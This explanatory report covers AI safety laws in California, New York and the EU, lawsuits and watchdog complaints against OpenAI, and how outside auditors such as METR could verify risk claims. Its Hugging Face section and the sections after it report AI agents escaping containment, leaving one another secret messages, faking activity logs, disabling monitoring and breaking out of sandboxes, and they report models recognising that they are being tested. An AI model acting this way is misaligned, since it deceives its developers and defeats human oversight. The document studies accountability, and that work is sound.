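New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have let the attorney general and the homeland security division read companies' safety protocols on request, redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, and a new office in the Department of Financial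 Services will oversee them.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
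| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include catastrophic ones. The Code of Practice covers these duties in its chapter on safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

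A signatory sends its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also sends a report on each covered model, normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the company must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to stating what would prove the company wrong. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the test was like.

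The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. A European official may therefore be able to check a claim that a reader of the system card can't.

The Commission has stronger powers than California's attorney general under SB 53. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company that responds to a document request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can reach 3% of revenue, which would be about $1 billion for a company with the $33.24 billion that Anthropic reported for nine months of 2026. That is about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. But the AI Act has no direct equivalent of California's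 ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

### Accusations about broken promises

Before these laws took effect, a company that broke a safety promise risked little more than criticism. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating international safety commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a model card. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and had explained earlier that the first version was "experimental". The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. SB 53 narrows it by covering any model a company makes available to others, unless the primary purpose of doing so is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could still try to describe a public experiment as an evaluation.

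Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

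OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

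Even if OpenAI's reading was right, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether it had followed the rule. The company said its tests and experts had found no long-range autonomy, but also that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The framework needed a clear condition and a test for it, and without them neither side could prove its case. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

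In September, the Midas Project made an accusation that was much easier to check. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet SB 53's requirements. The company promised there to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers in their system cards.

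Anyone can check whether OpenAI published the tiers. If OpenAI assessed catastrophic risks under this framework, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessments when it released the models. If it didn't assess the models as promised, it violated the framework. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover harmful manipulation, so the duty to publish is clearest for the other three categories. OpenAI might also argue that the preview was for evaluation and didn't count as a release, but that argument wouldn't apply to the two full releases.

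OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published assessments under that framework, including one that rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. However, the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI's public reply didn't explain where the missing tiers were. The maximum penalty is also unclear, because SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. It could be $3 million if each release counts once, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately.

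### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems, exposing a gap in what companies must report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most kinds of incident meet it only if someone is physically injured or a catastrophe causes harm. Neither is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

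OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary of METR's findings. That sounds close to the exception, but someone still has to judge whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if the governor hadn't vetoed it. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but called for a stronger version in August (Fortune, 2026).

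Officials turned to other powers. On 3 August, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama announced a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own in late September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

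California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed to test its experimental models in secure environments, under "strict control" and with "constant oversight".

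If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, that claim can be tested, and the company's own account is evidence against it. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The claim that its test environment was secure is harder to assess. No isolated environment is unbreakable, so OpenAI could argue that it promised only reasonable protection. It would have left much less room for dispute if it had stated which attacks the environment was built to withstand and how quickly staff would notice an escape.

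OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

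The complaint's cover page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), the practices that Bonta alleges are unfair competition include misleading safety statements. Under these older laws, a court can order OpenAI to change how it operates, which Bonta wants, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The Unfair Competition Law also doesn't require the state to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to. SB 53 expressly leaves the remedies under these older laws in place.

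Private groups can use the older law too. Earlier in November, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint begins with incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and another agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health database. Private plaintiffs normally must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups worried about a future catastrophe. Both lawsuits are new, and their allegations are unproven.

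### Whether liability makes companies vaguer

A company that publishes many exact claims will get some of them wrong. Suppose it makes 100, 3% of them are false despite reasonable care, the authorities discover half of the errors, and each costs $1 million. The expected penalty is

$$100 \times 0.03 \times 0.5 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$1.5\text{ million}.$$

If the company replaced all 100 claims with vague assurances, the expected penalty would be close to zero, so a cautious lawyer would choose the assurances.

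The OpenAI cases give this argument some support. In February, the company could defend itself by pointing to ambiguous wording, but in September it had no obvious defence because it had promised numbered tiers. OpenAI's candour has also been used against it. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also uses OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed how these disclosures were used. Similar incentives led companies to write the long, generic risk factors in securities filings.

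But fear of liability evidently didn't stop OpenAI from making its promise about risk tiers, which it wrote after SB 53 had made such promises binding and three months after the Midas Project's first accusation. The framework's four categories match the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess, and the code also calls for risk tiers. OpenAI says the document explains how its practices align with "specific regulatory requirements". The most likely explanation is that regulators asked for particular information and OpenAI's lawyers made a place for it in the framework. This is only one company, and a proper test would compare many frameworks from before and after January 2026.

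If that explanation is right, lawmakers can get precise statements by requiring specific fields. They could require a transparency report to give the exact version tested, the number of attempts, the safeguards that were on, the result and the threshold chosen beforehand, so that a vague answer would count as an omission. A company that hadn't measured something could write "not measured" and explain why, much as a drug company must state that it has no human data.

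An omission is also easier to detect than a falsehood. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by reading system cards, but showing that a published tier was wrong would require the test results. If leaving out the required claims cost the invented company $1 million and somebody was almost certain to notice, the expected cost of giving only vague assurances would rise from almost nothing to almost $1 million.

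Protection for reasonable mistakes lowers the expected penalty for precise claims. If it covered nine in ten of the company's honest errors, the expected penalty for its 100 exact claims would fall from $1.5 million to $150,000, well below the cost of leaving them out. These numbers are invented, and a company the size of OpenAI may worry more about bad publicity or private lawsuits than about either sum. But a penalty for omissions and protection for errors still work better together, because protection alone would leave vague assurances slightly cheaper than exact claims, and a penalty for omissions alone would still punish careful companies for honest mistakes.

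SB 53 already protects reasonable statements and penalises companies that fail to publish a compliant report. Its main weakness is that a report can comply without containing much information. The law also protects precise statements better than precise promises, since the good-faith exception doesn't apply to breaches of a framework. The legislature could extend some protection to a company that departs from its framework for a documented reason and reports the departure within days. That protection shouldn't cover a company that first claims its rules are ambiguous after someone accuses it of breaking them.

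Required fields have drawbacks too. Companies may fill them with the least informative answer allowed. A field designed for today's tests could also become useless within a year, so someone would have to keep the list of fields current. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates annually, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

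## What could an outside auditor verify, and with what access?

An auditor who can see an AI company's records and interview its staff could check most of the facts in the company's risk documents, including many that the public can't. But the auditor can't tell whether safeguards are "strong" until somebody defines the term. Several companies have recently given outsiders much deeper access, though mostly on the companies' own terms, and there are still few agreed criteria for judging what the outsiders find.

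### How accountants make claims auditable

A company's accounts might value its stock of goods at $40 million. Accountants break a figure like this into separate claims by management, called *assertions*: the goods exist, the company owns them, the list leaves nothing out, and the value is right. The auditor then tests each one.

To test existence, the auditor picks items from the company's inventory list and looks for them in the warehouse. To test completeness, the auditor picks items in the warehouse and looks for them on the list, because an auditor who starts only from the list can't discover what is missing from it. To test valuation, the auditor compares the recorded values with invoices and recent sale prices.

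It would be easy to make that mistake with an AI safeguard. Suppose a company claims that its biology filter screens every request, but 2% of requests actually bypass it. If the auditor picks requests from the filter's own log, the filter will have screened all of them, however many the auditor picks. If the auditor instead picks 150 requests at random from the servers' record of all traffic, the chance of missing the problem is only

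$$0.98^{150} \approx 0.05.$$

The filter's log would not have helped an auditor investigate Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering its contractors' conversations, because the setting that turned off the filter also turned off the logging.

The auditor also needs *criteria*, the rules for deciding whether a claim is right. Accounting standards generally require the company to value the goods in the warehouse at what it paid for them or what it can sell them for, whichever is lower. Without a rule like this, two honest accountants could value the same goods differently.

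An auditor gives *assurance*, an independent party's stated degree of confidence that a claim meets set criteria. An annual financial audit gives *reasonable* assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor collects enough evidence to state an opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. For *limited* assurance, the auditor mostly questions managers and looks for odd patterns in the figures, then reports that nothing came up to suggest a serious error. A hurried reader could easily mistake that report for a much stronger statement than it is.

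### Whether the criteria are good enough

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts, the criteria accountants use must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Suppose the invented company claims that its biology filter is "effective" and proposes to define that as letting through no more than 1% of 5,000 automated attacks. The filter let through 0.6%, so it would pass, but the criterion has a problem with each of the five requirements.

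| Quality | Problem with the criterion | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Automated attacks may not resemble what a determined person would try | Add attacks by skilled people with a set number of hours |
| Complete | It ignores requests that never reach the filter | Also require the filter to cover 99.9% of all traffic |
| Reliable | Two auditors could disagree about which attacks succeeded | Publish a scoring guide and name the filter version |
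| Neutral | The company wrote the attacks and may have trained the filter on them | Have outsiders write new attacks after the company freezes the filter |
| Understandable | Readers may take 1% for the chance of a catastrophe | Explain that it is a share of attacks, and that attackers can try again |

With these repairs, an auditor could give assurance that the filter meets the criteria. That wouldn't establish that 1% is low enough, which is a judgment someone has to make. In accounting, independent boards write the main standards, so a company can't just choose the rules that most flatter its profits. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, so an auditor who tests a model against one can confirm only that the company met it.

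### What each kind of access can settle

The table compares four levels of access, and each column includes the access to its left. Published text is whatever the company has released, and ordinary model access is what any customer gets. Privileged model access adds things customers can't have, such as versions without filters or the model's full reasoning. Internal records include logs, contracts, minutes and interviews with the staff who know what happened.

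| Claim | Published text | Ordinary model access | Privileged model access | Internal records and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past fact: "An outside team attacked the filter for two weeks in May." | Refutes it only if documents conflict | Adds almost nothing | Adds almost nothing | Confirms or refutes it from contracts and logs. Leaves open whether the records are genuine |
| Measurement: "The model answered 54 of 120 private questions." | Exposes bad arithmetic and missing conditions | Allows similar public tests, though filters may lower the score | Allows a repeat on the same version. Leaves open what happened in the original run | Confirms or refutes the count, and can reveal runs the company discarded |
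| Current control: "The filter screens every request." | Exposes exceptions the company has admitted | Shows whether the filter reacts on the public route | Shows what the filter catches, by comparing results with it on and off. Leaves other routes open | Confirms coverage for a sample of all traffic. Leaves open any route that nobody recorded |
| Promise: "No customer gets access until the filter passes its test." | Confirms release dates and published decisions | Confirms that customers have access | Shows whether the filter would pass now | Shows when the filter passed and who approved the release |
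| Judgement: "The remaining risk is low." | Exposes gaps in the argument | Can refute a premise, such as "the filter is hard to break" | Can refute premises about what the model can do without filters | Reveals dissent and contrary evidence. Leaves open whether the risk is low |

Privileged access is most useful for checking measurements. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry group of AI developers, outsiders who rerun a company's tests can find mistakes in the original run or discover that small changes to a prompt affect the score. But they need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which companies often find hard to supply. Rerunning everything is expensive, so assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a threshold.

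An outsider can also review a test's design without running it. This can show that a set of biology questions measures general knowledge rather than the skills an attacker needs, but it can't catch software errors that appear only when the test runs. A careful auditor would review the design and run the test, at least for the results that matter most to the company's conclusion.

An outside auditor's results also matter only if customers use the version the auditor tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors propose that auditors build a statistical signature from the tested model's outputs and check that the public model matches it.

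An auditor can only find out what the company itself believed from internal records, because testing the model would not reveal it. The private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was less certain than the public one that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

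### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a quick look from a thorough audit. Brundage et al. acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with filters on and off, and a limited set of documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
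| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, their training data and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
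| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident logs as well, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is close to what accountants call limited assurance, and some other industries wouldn't count it as an audit.

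At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release rule. This should catch sloppy work and selective reporting in the areas the auditor examines. But auditors at the two lower levels look for mistakes, and probably wouldn't detect a company that set out to deceive them.

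AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, such as a large training run that the company didn't disclose. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Brundage and co-authors suggest this level for uses such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

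The fee is unlikely to be the obstacle for the largest companies. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much roughly every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Staff time and the fear of leaks are probably bigger obstacles.

The scale's levels don't come with probabilities, so it would be hard to show that an auditor's "moderate" confidence was misplaced. Several of its co-authors also work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if auditing became common. But the scale requires auditors to state which kinds of error their work could not have found, which is the information readers most often lack.

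### What METR could see and what it could publish

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran the broadest test of outside access so far, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The report concludes that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

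Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report from the material that remained, and the companies had no right to approve it. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

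The exercise lasted about as long as an AAL-1 audit but examined whole companies, like an AAL-2 audit. METR was unusually frank about the exercise's limits. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise their own information. METR promised to flag a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it did not flag the removal of some interesting supporting details.

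METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because it couldn't solidly defend them and they weren't particularly relevant to the assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies too. These decisions may all have been reasonable, but readers can't learn from the report which company had the weakest controls.

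METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, seems to be part of it. In October, METR had published a review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, which it carried out under different terms.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
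| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models and a wide range of non-public information | Could remove its own information or leave quietly, but couldn't veto the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

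In these three cases, METR could show readers the least of its evidence where it had examined a single company most deeply. This is partly unavoidable, because the most informative evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is also what its competitors would most like to have. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It still let METR share its overall conclusions about risk, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

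Access has since deepened. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, the group behind the virology test, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have this access for their October review of the misalignment argument because METR had agreed to the review earlier.

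Employee-like access should make it much harder for a company to mislead an auditor by accident, because the auditor can look up answers instead of asking for them. It is less reliable for catching deliberate deception. In its first review of this kind, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR acknowledged at the time that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not have worked against a company trying to game the review.

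### How an auditor can vouch for evidence it can't show

Third-party attestation, the signed statement that STREAM accepts in place of dangerous details, can also cover trade secrets such as training methods.

In March, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The review covered five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR agreed with most of the labels, but pointed out that one passage was commercially sensitive without containing any intellectual property, and thought the safety label should also have mentioned Anthropic's operational security. It judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it added a qualification about one of them.

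A reader of that review learns how many passages are missing, why, and whether a critic who read them thinks the reasons are honest. But such a review covers only passages that the company marks as removed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as an internal survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarised the results in the report, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published more. A company can avoid a redaction by leaving evidence out of the report, so an attestation should cover both redactions and omitted evidence.

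For the invented company's virology test, a useful attestation might read:

> From 2 to 6 June, two of our virologists read all 120 questions and regraded all 1,200 responses, which we obtained directly from the institute. We counted 53 questions with at least one correct answer in ten attempts, and the company had counted 54. Both numbers fall between the registered cutoffs. The company withholds the questions because future models could train on them, and we accept that reason. We did not look for earlier runs of the test that the company might have discarded. The company paid us a fixed fee and could correct factual errors in this statement, but it could not change our conclusions.

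Readers no longer have to trust the company's counting, but they still have to trust that the virologists were competent and honest, that the responses came from version 3.4, and that the company didn't run the test several times and keep the result it liked. An auditor with access to the company's computing records could investigate whether it reported every run.

Attestation works best for facts like these, where a second expert would probably get nearly the same answer, and less well for interpretation. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers who can't see that evidence can do little except accept METR's conclusion or ignore it.

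The company can make the arrangement a little safer by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of the withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A court or regulator that obtains the file years later can then confirm that the company hasn't changed it since publishing the code.

Auditors have to keep what they see confidential, especially if they work for competing companies. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends borrowing "clean rooms" from company mergers, in which a separate team examines sensitive files in an isolated place and takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Software that lets each side keep its secrets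 during a test is less developed. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that no customers used.

With these protections available, confidentiality is a weak reason for refusing an auditor access. When financial auditors can't get the evidence they need, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors likewise draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, with a fair process for settling disputes. In METR's pilot, by contrast, a company could leave without readers knowing.

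### What auditors should disclose about themselves

An attestation moves the reader's trust from the company to the auditor, so readers need to know about the auditor too. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every audit report cover six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and which changes would make the findings out of date;
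- how they did it;
- which access, time, computing power and money they had;
- how the company or anyone else selected and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how a reader can ask for a correction.

For each subject, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from October 2023 to February 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. A report got 2 points for covering a subject comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally, and 0 for leaving it out. The reports described the tests much better than the relationship between tester and company. They averaged 1.25 for what was evaluated and 1.15 for how it was evaluated, but only 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid. Twelve reports mentioned the auditors' expertise, but only three mentioned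 their background.

The scores are almost two years old, and they measure disclosure rather than the quality of the work. All three METR reports in the sample scored zero for selection and payment, but METR now discloses much more. It says on its website that donors fund its work, that it has never taken money from AI companies, and that it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which supervises the same companies.

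Social ties, as well as money, can compromise an auditor. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

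Gyges is right about the lack of authority. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access, though doing so would hurt its reputation somewhat. The evidence on METR's independence is more mixed. METR published criticisms of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, which an auditor simply protecting a friend would be unlikely to do. But the published criticisms don't show what METR chose to leave out, and METR admits that relationships influenced some of its choices in the pilot.

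METR takes no payment for its assessments, but a system in which every large company needs an audit probably can't run on donations. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or an industry fund could assign the auditors and collect the fees instead. For AAL-3 audits, the paper would require the money to come from someone other than the company being audited.

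### The White House accord

These questions became urgent on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations but leaves the companies to police themselves for now. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the agreement's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

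The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). SpaceX now appears in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

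Anyone can check in January whether a company has announced an auditor. The announcement will reveal little about the company's models, because the pledge sets no date for the auditor to finish. The promise about the board meeting would be hard to break, since a company that held no meeting could say it had aimed to hold one.

The order of the deadlines is a bigger problem. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor hired in December may not have any criteria to audit against. Each company will also write its own standards, so by February there could be six different sets, and a company with low standards could get a better report than one with high standards.

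The accord also doesn't define an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it leaves open who is qualified, what independence requires, and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if the rules favoured accredited firms. That is a reason for caution about the suggested remedy, which includes accreditation where appropriate, but the accord does leave these questions open.

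Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, made a more basic criticism four days before the accord. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, since METR itself does this kind of work.

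Cotra's argument is strongest for judgements about losing control of AI. It applies less to ordinary facts, such as whether a filter covers all traffic, who can copy a model's weights, or whether a company ran the tests it described. An auditor doesn't need a science of AI motives to check these. Accountants already examine companies' information security against published criteria, and Desai reports that an accountants' association recently began combining such examinations with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

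Companies may also benefit from hiring auditors early, because an auditor who has seen a company's logs knows which claims its records could support and can help write better criteria. But a firm that helps design the controls and then audits them is judging its own work, as Desai also points out. Companies could avoid this by hiring one firm to help with the design and another to do the audit.

Until audit criteria exist, AI auditors could use what accountants call *agreed-upon procedures*. The auditor carries out a specific list of checks and reports the result of each, but gives no overall conclusion. For example, an auditor could pick 150 requests at random from a company's server records and report that 147 of them appeared in the biology filter's log, without judging whether the filter was adequate. The company would then have to explain the three missing requests.

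## What would a rewritten disclosure look like, and what would remain a matter of judgement?

A company could turn much of a system card into a table of checkable claims, but someone would still have to argue from those claims that the risk is low. That argument can fail even if every claim is true. Anthropic's November 2026 documents for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, contain precise measurements of the model's behaviour alongside a one-word rating of its danger.

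### Seven claims about one model

Anthropic released the model in two forms on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour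 as low.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised its tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more.

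Teams used the model on difficult biology projects, and graders scored the resulting reports. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. METR (2026) tested the model's ability to do AI research and summarised its findings in the system card.

The claim register below covers seven statements from these documents. "Missing" means that the statement doesn't come with that information. Anthropic may have it on file or give it elsewhere, but a register is useful because it puts the information next to the claim.

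| No. | Claim | Kind | Evidence | Access needed | Refuting finding | Date | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model | Past fact | Missing | Internal records | The two sets of weights differ | 9 November 2026 | Missing |
| 2 | Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Measurement | Test transcripts | Internal records | A recount gives a different rate | Missing | Missing |
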